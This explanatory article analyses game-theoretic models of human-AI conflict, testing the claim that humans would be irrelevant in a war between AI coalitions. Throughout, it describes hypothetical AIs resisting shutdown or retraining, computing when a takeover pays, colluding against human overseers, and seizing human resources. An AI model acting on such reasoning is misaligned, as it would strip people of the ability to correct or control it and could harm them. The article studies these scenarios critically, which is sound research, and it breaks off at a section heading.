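# Game-theoretic models of human-AI conflict and the claim that humans would be irrelevant in a war between AI coalitions

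## The claim and the game theory needed to test it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other decision-makers choose. Economists use it to analyse auctions and price wars, and political scientists use it to analyse arms races. In recent years a few writers have applied it to a possible conflict between humans and very capable AI systems, mostly in models with two players, a single AI and humanity as a whole. A different, informal claim, found mostly on internet forums, is that if several AIs, each far more capable than people, came into conflict, they would fight or settle among themselves, and humans would be irrelevant.

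Some people expect a world with many competing AIs to be safer than a world with one, either because the AIs would hold each other in check or because humans could play them off against each other. If humans would be irrelevant in a war between AI coalitions, those checks would protect only the AIs.

### Who makes the claim

The best-known statement of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. On Twitter, Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the website Quora, asked for the strongest arguments against a future in which powerful AI is widely available and a balance of power among AI systems keeps the law enforceable. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences (AIs far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything) would "form a natural coalition that excludes mammals", with "a balance of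 power among them, but not with us in it". His reason was that such AIs could verify each other's commitments in ways that people cannot.

D'Angelo objected that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that all the lawyers together could not casually exterminate everyone else. He added that a coalition of AIs would have no instrumental interest in protecting people, unless somebody had built at least one AI that did not want to exterminate them. The argument therefore assumes that the AIs can make deals with each other, that they are strong enough to exterminate people, and that they have no motive to keep people around. Any one of these assumptions could fail while the others held.

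Yudkowsky put the claim in the language of game theory in 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In point 34, he says that in a world with humanity and twenty superintelligences with different goals, the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is for the superintelligences to cooperate with each other and not with humanity. He adds in the next point that schemes for playing AIs off against each other stop working once the AIs can reason about each other's code. He uses the technical term "equilibrium" but gives no payoffs, set of available choices or proof. His assertion rests on the observation that humans cannot reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence.

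The fullest informal version of the claim is *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum essay about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with at least human ability across the board. It disputes the idea that AIs with clashing goals, set to supervise one another, would betray each other to their human overseers. It argues that mutual hatred has seldom stopped the strong from exploiting the weak together, citing oligarchs who fear one another and colonial powers with a long history of bloodshed between them. The essay suggests that the reason is bandwidth, because strong parties negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the weak party, whose interests drop out of the deal.

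The essay illustrates the mechanism with a story. Two industrial nations arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe, and they hate each other much more than they hate the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to guide one nation to the resources it seeks and lead the other into a trap, in return for protection. The nation considers the offer honestly. But its diplomats meet their rivals many times before they next meet the tribe, and they use the offer as a bargaining chip in other disputes. The rivals grow suspicious, work out what the tribe is planning and make a better counter-offer. The two nations then settle at the tribe's expense.

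*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) puts the claim in more academic terms. It states that if two AIs can reach their goals more easily by collaborating at the expense of humans, it is rational for them to do so, even if nobody programmed them to collude. The paper gives no model for this statement, but calls for more research on settings with several AIs.

Nobody seems to have derived the claim from a published formal model. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) proves results about one AI facing one unified human authority. He only conjectures that, among several AIs, a single one with nothing to lose by seizing power could destabilise the whole system, and he leaves coalition theory to later work. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also treats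 humanity and AI as two players. It takes up Totschnig's proposal to model them with an assurance game, in which both sides do best if both cooperate but each fears being the only one to do so. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) models a conflict between two political movements, one for restricting AI and one for deploying it without limits, rather than a conflict between AIs.

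One model does include rival superintelligences, and its result counts against the claim. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, supposes that every AI is too strong for humans to punish, but that humans can move part of their production from one AI's territory to another's. An AI that cares enough about its future income then takes less from the people in its territory, to keep them from moving production elsewhere. The result depends on rivalry, and Thompson notes that humans lose this option if the AIs collude. The model therefore won't persuade someone who already expects the AIs to form a coalition without humans, but it shows that weakness alone does not make people irrelevant.

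### The terms

A *player* is a decision-maker in a game. A model may count all of humanity, or all AIs, as one player, as Saklakov does when he lets a single "human" choose between trusting an AI and shutting it down. A *payoff* is a number that measures how well an outcome meets a player's own goals. For an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a world with two billion paperclips has a higher payoff than a world with one billion, regardless of what happens to the people in it.

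The next terms are easiest to explain with a small game. Two AIs, A and B, each choose whether to arm or disarm. If both disarm, each gets 3. If both arm, each gets 1, because weapons are expensive. An AI that arms alone gets 4, and its disarmed rival gets 0.

A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. Arming is dominant here, since it gives A 4 instead of 3 if B disarms, and 1 instead of 0 if B arms. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Both arming is a Nash equilibrium, because an AI that disarmed alone would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. Both AIs would prefer that both disarm, but that is not an equilibrium, because either could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by arming.

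A game can have more than one equilibrium. If the payoff for arming alone falls from 4 to 2, the game becomes an assurance game, in which "both disarm" is an equilibrium and "both arm" remains one. *AGI Ruin* (point 34) calls cooperation among twenty superintelligences without humanity a natural equilibrium. Even if it is an equilibrium, there may be others, and calling one of them natural needs a separate argument.

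A *binding agreement* is one that no party can profit from breaking, because something enforces it. In the original game, a disarmament treaty binds A and B if arming always brings a penalty of 2, since being the only one to arm would then yield 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from keeping the treaty. A *coalition* is a group of players that act together against others or divide gains among themselves. For example, A and B form a coalition if they join forces against a third AI and split its data centres.

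A *misaligned AI* pursues goals its makers did not want. An example is a system built to manage a power grid that instead seeks control of the grid for its own ends. Both formal papers use narrower definitions. Saklakov defines a misaligned agent as one whose reward contains no penalty for harming or disempowering humans, and Thompson defines it as one that gives human welfare zero weight. An AI with strange goals and a slight concern for people is misaligned in the broad sense but not in Thompson's, and it might well leave people something after a victory in which they lost everything else.

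### Two senses of "irrelevant"

A player is *irrelevant to the outcome* if nothing it does changes who wins or what the others choose. It is *irrelevant to the settlement* if it gets no share of what the others divide. People arguing on forums tend to switch between these two meanings, but neither implies the other.

Suppose two AI coalitions, A and B, fight over the world's industry, and the stronger side wins. A has strength 100, B has 99 and humanity has 2. If humans stay out, A wins. If they join B, their combined strength is 101 and B wins, so humans are relevant to the outcome. But if B promised them a reward and then keeps everything because nothing enforces the promise, humans are irrelevant to the settlement.

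If B's strength is only 80, A wins whatever humans do. Suppose also that neither AI adjusts its plans because of humans. After the war, A leaves people their farms and mines because buying from them is cheaper than replacing them, so humans get a share even though they were irrelevant to the outcome.

If B stays at 80 and A has no use for people either, humans are irrelevant in both senses, with no influence and no share. The war can still kill them, because it takes place on the planet where they live. Weapons aimed at B's data centres can kill the people around them, and Yudkowsky mentioned to D'Angelo that an AI in a hurry might build so many fusion plants that their waste heat boils the oceans. Either could happen without any AI having a policy towards humans.

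The informal arguments give much less support to the claim that nothing humans do would affect the war than to the weaker claim that humans would get no share of the settlement. In the story of the two nations, the tribe's offer changes what the nations say to each other and provokes a counter-offer. The tribe is therefore relevant to the outcome by the definition above, even though it gets no share. The twenty superintelligences of *AGI Ruin* likewise exclude humanity from their cooperation, which concerns the settlement.

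The claim is also hard to reconcile with one of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting extermination. He told D'Angelo that an AI would not want humans to build further superintelligences that could compete with it. If that is a reason to act, then what humans can do affects what the AIs choose, so humans are relevant to the outcome. Being relevant may be worse for humans than being irrelevant, because it gives the AIs a reason to remove them.

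### The argument in four premises

Put as an explicit argument, the claim needs something like the following premises.

1. The war is between AIs or groups of AIs, each far stronger than humanity.
2. Adding humans to a side does not change who wins.
3. AIs can make binding agreements with each other that humans cannot join.
4. The winners gain nothing by keeping humans as partners or respecting their property.

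Premise 1 describes the situation, but premise 2 does not follow from it. In the example with strengths of 100, 99 and 2, each AI is about fifty times as strong as humanity, and humans still decide the war. Premise 2 depends on how the gap between the two sides compares with what humans can add, and a large gap between AIs and humans does not settle that.

The claim that humans are irrelevant to the outcome requires premises 1 and 2, but not 3 or 4. Premise 2 must also be broadened to say that no AI changes its conduct because of anything humans might do, since the definition of irrelevance covers what the other players choose as well as who wins. In Thompson's model with rival AIs, for example, humans cannot defeat any of the AIs, but the prospect that people will leave changes how much an AI takes.

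Irrelevance to the settlement always needs premise 4, because a winner that gains by keeping people productive may leave them a share without any treaty. But premise 4 is not enough by itself. An AI that expects to have no use for humans after the war might still have promised them a share in return for help during it, and if the promise was binding, they would receive that share. To rule this out, the argument needs either premise 3, so that humans could never have obtained such a promise, or a strong form of premise 2 in which humans add nothing to any side (coalition theory calls such a party a null player), so that no side would have promised anything for their help. The forum versions nearly always rely on premise 3.

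"Gain" in premise 4 has to mean gain by the winner's own goals. An AI that cares a little about people gains a little by sparing them, so the premise assumes a degree of misalignment close to Thompson's zero weight. A reply posted under *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* disputes this assumption. It predicts that partly aligned AIs would form a coalition around their shared partial concern for humanity, and that the misaligned ones would band together only in response, as the Axis powers did against the Allies. Humans would then have a side in the war, and some claim on the result if that side won. Like the claim it answers, this prediction is asserted rather than derived, but it shows how much that claim depends on every AI in the war being indifferent to people.

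Premises 1 and 3 are also in tension. If AIs can make binding agreements as easily as in premise 3, they have a reason to divide the prize without fighting, but in premise 1 they fight. The two are consistent if agreements hold within each coalition but not between coalitions, or if the war ends in a treaty that only AIs can sign. Yudkowsky's scenario fits neither case, because all twenty superintelligences cooperate from the start. There is no war between AI coalitions, and the only party left for the AIs to be in conflict with is humanity.

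## Models that treat humanity and AI as two players

The most detailed two-player model of human-AI conflict appeared in a law journal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask whether giving AIs legal rights would make a violent conflict less likely. They begin with present law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. The AI has no rights or duties, and the company may copy, retrain or delete it at will.

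Salib and Goldstein argue that this arrangement pushes both sides towards violence. An AI that shares 40% of a company's goals is worth much less to the company than a replacement that shares 80%, so the company will want to switch it off or retrain it. The AI has a reason to resist, because it cannot pursue its goals if it is switched off. If it resists, the police, the courts and perhaps the army will take the company's side, which gives the AI a reason to act against people in general, not just the company.

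### The state of nature

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game they call the "state of nature", in which AIs and humans each either attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that keeps the other side from pursuing its own goals. Humans can attack an AI by shutting it down, retraining it or controlling it totally. A side that ignores the other leaves it alone and pursues its own projects. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

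| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs in the same order as in the arming game between A and B in the previous section. Attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides because it brings 1000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5000 instead of 3000 if the other side holds back. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although each side would get 3000 if both held back.

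The numbers are arbitrary. As Salib and Goldstein point out, any other four payoffs in the same order would give the same equilibrium.

### What the matrix assumes

The order of the payoffs does depend on assumptions about what such a war would be like. The first is that a side can gain by attacking, because the winner takes resources that the loser would have used. The second is that attacks destroy things, so the two payoffs add up to 6000 in peace, 5000 after a one-sided attack and 2000 after a mutual one. The third is that offence has the advantage over defence, so a side under attack gets 1000 if it has also attacked and 0 if it has not. Salib and Goldstein defend these assumptions as reasonable and close to those in classic models of great-power conflict, but they offer no evidence specific to AI.

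They also assume that attacks are total, because a limited strike would be foolish. An AI that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown would face reprisals from a much larger group of people, and humans who disabled an AI only temporarily should expect it to strike back. Each side therefore tries to disempower the other permanently. This rules out a war that stops halfway or a deal that divides the resources in advance. James Fearon's bargaining model of war starts from the possibility of such a deal.

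These models treat all AIs as one player and all humans as another. Salib and Goldstein justify the single AI player by arguing that many copies of one system with the same goals would act as a single decision-maker, and that the first AGI might crowd out investment in others. This may be true at the start, but a war between AI coalitions needs at least two AI players. A single payoff for all humans also leaves out conflicts of interest among them. Salib and Goldstein say that the company gets the benefit of shutting down a misaligned AI while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone, so a company might attack when humanity as a whole would do better to hold back.

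The last assumption concerns the AI's strength. Salib and Goldstein sort AIs into three classes:

- *Low-power* systems are those that humans can reliably control, however much their interests clash. The example is GPT-4, which its owner could turn off at once.
- *Moderate-power* systems have roughly human-level abilities, with a wide margin in both directions. They have some chance of escaping human control, but all-out war would be risky for them.
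- *High-power* systems could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to.

The matrix describes only moderate-power systems. Salib and Goldstein expect these to be common in the short and medium term and think law can still influence them. They describe high-power systems as "too strong to do much about". Such a system might need nothing from humans and face no risk in destroying them. They do not equate high power with superintelligence, since an AI far more capable than people might still gain by trading with them.

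### Rights that make the AI obey

Salib and Goldstein next consider "basic negative rights", which protect an AI from the worst treatment, such as deletion or a forced change of its goals. These rights do not free the AI to pursue its goals, and humans can still make it work for them nearly all the time. In the game with these rights, humans choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying.

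| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

Only the payoffs in the bottom-left cell have changed, from 0 to 1500 for the AI and from 5000 to 3500 for humans. Exploiting the AI is still dominant for humans, who get 1000 instead of 0 if it attacks and 3500 instead of 3000 if it obeys. But an exploited AI now gets 1500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking. In the only Nash equilibrium, humans exploit and the AI obeys, and both sides do better than they did in the first matrix, where the outcome was war.

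As Salib and Goldstein point out, this peace oddly depends on humans exploiting the AI. If humans stopped, the AI would get 5000 by attacking them and only 3000 by keeping the peace.

Salib and Goldstein do not recommend these rights, because the equilibrium is fragile. If the rights transfer a value of *t* from humans to the AI, the AI obeys only when *t* is more than the 1000 it would get by fighting. Humans keep 5000 − *t*, and they prefer exploiting an obedient AI to ignoring it only when this amount is more than 3000, so *t* must be less than 2000. The matrix uses 1500, the middle of this range.

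If war is slightly more destructive, so that a one-sided attack gives the attacker a payoff of 3999, the game without rights is still a prisoner's dilemma. But *t* would have to be both above 1000 and below 999, which is impossible. If lawmakers set *t* at 1500 anyway, humans would rather ignore an obedient AI than exploit it. An ignored AI would attack, humans would then go back to exploiting it, and it would obey again, so no pair of choices is stable. In general, these rights can secure peace only if a one-sided attack brings more than 4000, whereas the prisoner's dilemma arises as soon as it brings more than 3000. Whether the rights can work therefore depends on the size of the payoffs and not just their order, and nobody knows their size.

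Humans also can't credibly promise these rights. Whatever the AI gains from them, humans lose, so humans always have a reason to revoke them, and more generous rights give them a stronger reason. An AI that expects this will attack while it can, and humans who expect the attack will strike first. The problem gets worse if the AI is growing stronger, because humans may then prefer a war now to large concessions later. Salib and Goldstein instead propose contract and property rights, which are meant to make continued trade worth more to both sides than victory.

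### Stag hunt and chicken

Salib and Goldstein mention that an assurance game (also known as a stag hunt) or a game of chicken could also model the state of nature. They give no payoffs for either, but small changes to their first matrix produce both. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of the three to escape. That is a good reason to plan for a prisoner's dilemma, but it isn't evidence that humans and AIs would be in one.

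The game can become a stag hunt if the two sides depend on each other. An AI that destroyed humanity would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips, and humans who shut the AI down would lose much of their economy. If these losses reduce the payoff from attacking alone from 5000 to 2500, peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. The arming game likewise had two equilibria once arming alone brought less than joint disarmament.

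Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on what the players expect. If the AI thinks that humans will attack with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 1000*q* + 2500(1 − *q*) from attacking and 3000(1 − *q*) from ignoring them. Ignoring them is better only if *q* is below one third. So even in this more hopeful game, the AI will attack if it thinks there is a 40% chance that humans will.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver wants to keep going if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will not. The state of nature is different, because a side that gives way there loses everything and might as well fight. The game becomes chicken only if attacks are limited. Suppose a one-sided attacker gets 3500 and the victim keeps 1500, as in the matrix with rights. The victim now prefers giving way (1500)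 to fighting back (1000), while a side with a peaceful opponent still prefers attacking (3500) to peace (3000).

This game has two equilibria in which one side attacks and the other submits. It has a third in which each side attacks with probability one half, so they fight a quarter of the time. In chicken, a player gains by being visibly unable to back down. An AI that could prove it would never yield would force humans to submit, and humans might force the AI to submit if they had a retaliation system that nobody could switch off.

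### The confrontation model

Salib and Goldstein choose their payoffs by hand, while Saklakov's January 2026 model calculates them for a single AI from assumptions about its situation. The AI earns a reward *r* in every time step in which it runs. It values later rewards less, multiplying them by a discount factor *γ* (gamma) for each step of delay, so an AI with *γ* near 1 is very patient. In each step, humans shut the AI down for good with probability *p*, after which it earns nothing.

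The AI can also "confront" humans, which means taking control so that nobody can ever shut it down. This costs it a one-time amount *C* and the reward for that step. The takeover always succeeds, and afterwards the AI earns *r* per step for ever. Saklakov compares the value of the two courses:

- never confronting is worth *r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*));
- confronting at once is worth *γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*.

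His central parameter, Δ (delta), is the second value minus the first. It measures how much the AI gains by taking over. The AI does better by taking over if Δ is positive and by cooperating if Δ is negative.

For an AI with *r* = 1, *γ* = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown in each step, cooperation is worth 50.25 and a takeover is worth 99 − *C*. Δ is positive as long as *C* is below 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to be safe from shutdown. With *γ* = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, it would give up only about 3.7. With *γ* = 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown, it would not take over even if *C* were zero. Saklakov also claims, using a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that avoid shutdown, that almost every misaligned AI has a positive Δ. His formula supports a weaker claim, since an impatient AI, or one with a high *C*, has a negative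 Δ even if it is misaligned.

Saklakov then adds a human player, who either trusts the AI or tries to shut it down first, while the AI either cooperates or fights. If Δ is negative, an AI that humans trust will cooperate, and humans have no reason to shut down a useful system that won't attack them, so peace is an equilibrium. If Δ is positive, the AI will betray humans who trust it. Humans foresee this and try to shut the AI down first, so peace is no longer an equilibrium.

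Saklakov says that no stable peace exists even when Δ is zero. This claim is too strong by the usual definition, because an indifferent AI gains nothing by switching to fighting, so peace is still a Nash equilibrium. He argues that humans would not rely on such an AI, but his proof is informal and describes the payoffs in words such as "high" and "very low". A negative Δ doesn't guarantee peace. If an AI that expects a strike would do better by fighting than by submitting, mutual attack is also an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt.

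A more serious problem is that Saklakov keeps *p* fixed when he moves from the AI's decision to the game, even though the human player now chooses whether to trust the AI. If trusting the AI meant never shutting it down, *p* would be zero and Δ would equal −*C* − *r*, which is negative however patient the AI is, unless a takeover itself brings the AI a net gain. Otherwise, Δ can be positive only if humans who trust the AI today are still fairly likely to shut it down later. This is realistic, since no government can bind its successors. But it means that war occurs in this model because humans cannot make a binding promise to leave the AI running, not just because the AI is strong or has strange goals.

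The model also leaves out the most obvious reason for conquest, which is to take human resources. The AI earns the same *r* before and after a takeover, so it gains only safety. If human resources raised its reward from 1 to 1.2 per step and *γ* were 0.99, the AI would accept a one-time loss of up to 18.8 to take over, even if humans could never shut it down. Salib and Goldstein's payoff of 5000 for a successful attack includes a gain of this kind.

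Two further assumptions matter for the result. The first is that both players know the sign of Δ, although Saklakov cites results in computer science which suggest that calculating it for a complex AI could be infeasible. Humans who cannot tell a peaceful AI from a hostile one may strike at both. The second is that the AI gains nothing by waiting, because a takeover never becomes easier. An AI that grows stronger over time might cooperate for years and take over once that had become easy, so humans could infer little about its later choices from its earlier good behaviour.

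### The off-switch game and the evolutionary games

These models differ in how much they prove. Salib and Goldstein solve both of their matrices, though for payoffs they chose. Saklakov solves the AI's decision exactly but doesn't solve the game he builds on it. The stag hunt and chicken games above are also solved, but their numbers are only illustrations.

The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, is also a solved model, but it concerns whether an AI will let a human switch it off. In Saklakov's summary, an ordinary rational agent disables the switch unless uncertainty or some other incentive makes leaving it alone better. Suppose an AI wants what its user wants, but thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. Letting her decide is worth 5 on average, because she will allow the plan if it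 is good and stop it if it is bad. The AI therefore has a reason to keep the switch. An AI that doesn't care what humans want gains nothing from their judgement, so the result does not apply to the AIs that the forum arguments describe.

Biologists developed evolutionary games to explain contests between animals. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, apply two of these games, hawk-dove and the war of attrition, to competition between humans and AI, along with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They chose these three from a list of thirteen because the games are widely accepted by biologists and seemed relevant.

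In the hawk-dove game, animals meet in pairs and compete for a prize. Hawks fight for it, and doves retreat from hawks and share with other doves. If the prize is worth 4 points and an injury takes away 10, two hawks get −3 each on average, because each has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured. A hawk that meets a dove gets 4 and the dove gets 0, and two doves get 2 each. Hawks do better the rarer they are, so the population settles at 40% hawks, where both types average 1.2. The payoffs are ranked in the same order as in the game of chicken.

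Doreswamy and Horstmanshof infer that humans and AIs will probably reach a similar mixture of conflict and cooperation. This does not follow, because the mixture is stable in a single population whose members meet each other but unstable if humans only ever face AIs. If AIs become slightly more aggressive than the mixture requires, humans do better by retreating, and as more humans retreat, AIs gain even more from aggression. Eventually AIs always fight for the prize and humans always give way. The reverse can also happen, if humans become the more aggressive side. The game also explains how strategies spread over many contests, so it does not describe a war that happens once.

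In a war of attrition, two rivals hold out for a prize while their losses mount, and the first to quit loses. When the rivals are alike, each picks its quitting time at random, and on average their combined losses equal the value of the prize. Humans and AIs would not be alike, and if an AI lost almost nothing by waiting, humans would have little reason to begin the contest. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof allow for such lopsided results but do not work any out for a conflict with AI.

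The simulation represents people who consult ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about health policy and regulation. It weights the human player's traits by how often a set of eight papers mentions them, and the AI's traits include cooperation, memory and autonomy. Runs with Claude tend towards cooperation, partly because Claude is given a relatively high cooperation score at the start. The simulation does not represent a violent conflict, so the hawk-dove game and the war of attrition are only analogies for a war between humans and AI.

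### When human choices make no difference

None of these models was designed to test whether humans would be irrelevant, but the first matrix can be used to examine the question. An AI that attacks gets 5000 if humans ignore it and only 1000 if they attack too. Human resistance reduces the AI's payoff by four fifths and turns a clear victory into a war that is ruinous for both sides. Humans are relevant to the outcome because of the payoffs Salib and Goldstein chose.

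But attacking is the AI's dominant strategy, so it attacks whatever humans do. A player can therefore change who wins even when it cannot change its opponent's decision.

To make humans irrelevant to the outcome, the payoffs for mutual attack would have to change from 1000, 1000 to 5000, 0. The AI would then attack, and win, whether or not humans resisted. This is enough if both sides move at the same time. But a human attack on an AI that has not attacked still gives humans 5000 and the AI 0, so humans could win by striking before the AI was ready. For their choices to make no difference whatever the timing, a human attack must also fail against a peaceful AI. The matrix might then look like this, with 500 as the cost to humans of an attack that achieves nothing:

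| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 5000, 0 | 5000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 3000, 2500 | 3000, 3000 |

The AI's payoffs no longer depend on what humans do. It attacks because its payoff is 5000 if it attacks and 3000 if it doesn't, and humans get nothing. They are irrelevant to both the outcome and the settlement.

This is the high-power AI that Salib and Goldstein set aside and that the forum arguments are about. Salib and Goldstein's result therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that humans would be irrelevant. The last matrix does not support the claim either, because the claim is one of its assumptions. A matrix can show how irrelevance would affect the payoffs, but whether an AI could be strong enough to produce those payoffs depends on weapons, factories and computers.

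The AI's motive is also different in the last matrix. In the state of nature, the AI attacks partly to take resources and partly to keep humans from shutting it down. If humans cannot harm it, its only reason to attack is the resources. Suppose that taking them uses up so much that an attack brings the AI 2800, whatever humans do. It will then leave humans alone, and they will keep their 3000, although they have no more power over the outcome than before. So even an AI that humans cannot influence need not attack them. That depends on what it gains by attacking, which the fourth premise in the previous section covers.

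In Saklakov's model, the AI's takeover never fails, but humans can still affect whether the AI attempts one. If *γ* is 0.99 and a takeover costs 10, Δ is 38.75 when the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, so the AI attacks. When the chance is 0.1%, Δ is about −2 and the AI does not attack. Humans are therefore relevant to the outcome, because they can prevent a war by becoming less likely to shut the AI down.

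These models all have one AI player and one human player, so whatever the payoffs, they cannot represent humans helping one AI coalition against another. Humans might matter in a war between AI coalitions by giving such help, as in the earlier example with strengths of 100, 99 and 2.

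## Bargaining models of war and the share of the weaker side

Political scientists often treat war as a failure of bargaining. Fighting kills people and destroys property, so two sides that can foresee the result would both gain by agreeing on something close to it in advance. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states sometimes fail to do so. His model gives the share that a weaker side can keep. The matrices in the previous section could not do that because their players could not negotiate a division.

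### Fearon's model

An AI and humanity dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. The AI wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the AI *cA* and humans *cH*. War is then worth *p* − *cA* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *cH* to humans. Neither side will accept a deal worth less to it than war, so the AI's share must be at least *p* − *cA* and at most *p* + *cH*, or the whole prize if that sum is more than 1. The shares between these limits, which both sides prefer to war, form the *bargaining range*.

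Suppose *p* is 0.95, *cA* is 0.03 and *cH* is 0.04. War is then worth 0.92 to the AI and 0.01 to humans. Humans would rather fight than accept less than 1% of the prize, and the AI would rather fight than leave them more than 8%. This range is seven percentage points wide because war would destroy 7% of the prize's value, which a deal lets the two sides share.

How the two sides share the gain from avoiding war depends on the bargaining procedure. *Causes of War*, a survey of the field by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), describes the extreme case, in which one side can make a final offer that the other must accept or fight. The side making the offer gives the other only what the other would get from war. Humans would keep 1% if the AI made the final offer and 8% if they made it themselves.

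If *p* is 1, the AI is certain to win, but war is still worth only 0.97 to it. Humans can therefore keep up to 3%, which is exactly what the AI would lose by fighting. They can do this with no chance of winning, as long as fighting them would cause the AI some loss. The bargaining range shrinks to a human share of zero only if the AI is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting.

But a human share of zero lies inside the bargaining range whenever *p* is 1, and an AI with the final offer can demand everything. Humans who are certain to lose a war do better by submitting, because fighting would leave them with nothing and a further loss of 0.04. They would also accept a share of zero at *p* = 0.97, because a 3% chance of winning is worth less to them than the 4% they would lose by fighting.

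An AI might still offer something if it could not predict how people would respond. Fearon notes that small nations sometimes fight wars they expect to lose, as Finland did against the Soviet Union, to become known as hard to subjugate. Suppose the AI thinks people would certainly accept 1% but might fight if offered nothing. It would lose 0.01 by offering the 1%, or 0.03 if it offered nothing and they fought, so it does better to offer the 1% if it puts the chance of a fight above one third.

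### What a small share is worth

Three per cent of the prize could be a lot or very little, because the costs of war in the model are measured relative to the value each side places on winning. Suppose the prize is 100 factories and a war would destroy as much output as three of them produce. Humans can then keep up to three factories. If the prize grows to 1,000 factories, humans can still keep up to three, which is now only 0.3% of the prize. But if the AI learns to get ten times as much out of each factory, and a war would still destroy the same amount of output, the AI would rather fight than leave humans even one factory.

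In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) expects something like the last case. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without a deal, and for humans this may be much worse than life before AI. Mohseni considers an AI that cares nothing for people and needs nothing from them. A deal with such an AI can leave people better off than before AI only if the fraction of its output that the AI would lose in a war is larger than the share of resources people need to regain their old standard of living.

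In Mohseni's example, the share of resources people need is 1/*s*, where *s* is the number of times more productive AI has made resources in human hands. If *s* is 10, people need 10% of all resources, and a war that costs the AI 3% cannot secure that share. They could manage on 3% only if *s* were more than 33. A settlement within Fearon's bargaining range can therefore still be a disaster for people. Mohseni assumes, but does not derive, that the costs humans can impose will shrink relative to the AI's output as the AI improves.

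Even the 3% depends on peace taking few resources to maintain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a state may prefer war if permanently deterring an enemy takes more resources than eliminating it. Suppose the AI would lose 0.03 in conquering humanity, but would otherwise have to spend 0.05 on guarding its power stations against sabotage. War is then worth 0.97 to it and peace at most 0.95, even if people ask for nothing. To survive, people would have to be harmless as well as undemanding, or convince the AI that they were.

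### Disagreement about the odds

Some readers find the bargaining model reassuring. One commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* writes that if war is usually costly, as many social scientists believe, it makes sense to expect AIs to compromise with humans. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses the same model but is more pessimistic. He argues that the two main reasons bargaining fails, disagreement about who would win and the inability to make lasting promises, would be unusually strong between humans and AIs.

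Goldstein limits the argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He compares a much stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill, because the stronger side's costs approach zero as the gap in power grows. In Fearon's terms, *p* is then close to 1 and *cA* is close to 0, so the bargaining range almost disappears.

Disagreement about the odds can leave no deal that both sides would accept, even when both want peace. In the first example, the AI expects to win with probability 0.95 and won't accept less than 92%. If humans believe that their own chance is 20% instead of 5%, they won't accept less than 16%. The two demands add up to 108%, so no deal can meet both. Any human estimate above 12% is enough to prevent a deal. The less the two sides expect to lose by fighting, the smaller the error that can cause a war, so the danger is greater if AIs can fight with few losses.

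Goldstein gives many reasons to expect such errors. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its test scores, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. The war would involve new weapons, and some old ones, such as poison gas, would have no effect on software. He also expects people to be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could ever be more than an obedient tool.

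The two sides could try to correct these errors by showing each other what they can do. Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 to explain why this often fails. Russian leaders underrated the Japanese army, but Japan couldn't correct them. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's boasts, and revealing its plan would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI that had found a way to disable a country's power grid would face the same problem, since a demonstration would let engineers fix the weakness.

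According to Baliga and Sjöström, a compromise that gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning can guarantee peace if the sides know each other's strength and are unsure only about how much the other dislikes fighting. When each side's strength is private information, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if treaties are binding. A weak side would claim to be strong, so a strong side can get a larger share only by running some risk of war.

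Disagreement of this kind may start a war, but it does not change who wins. People who wrongly believe they have a 20% chance of winning can force an AI to fight them. This makes them relevant to what the AI does, though they will probably end up with nothing.

### Deals that would not last

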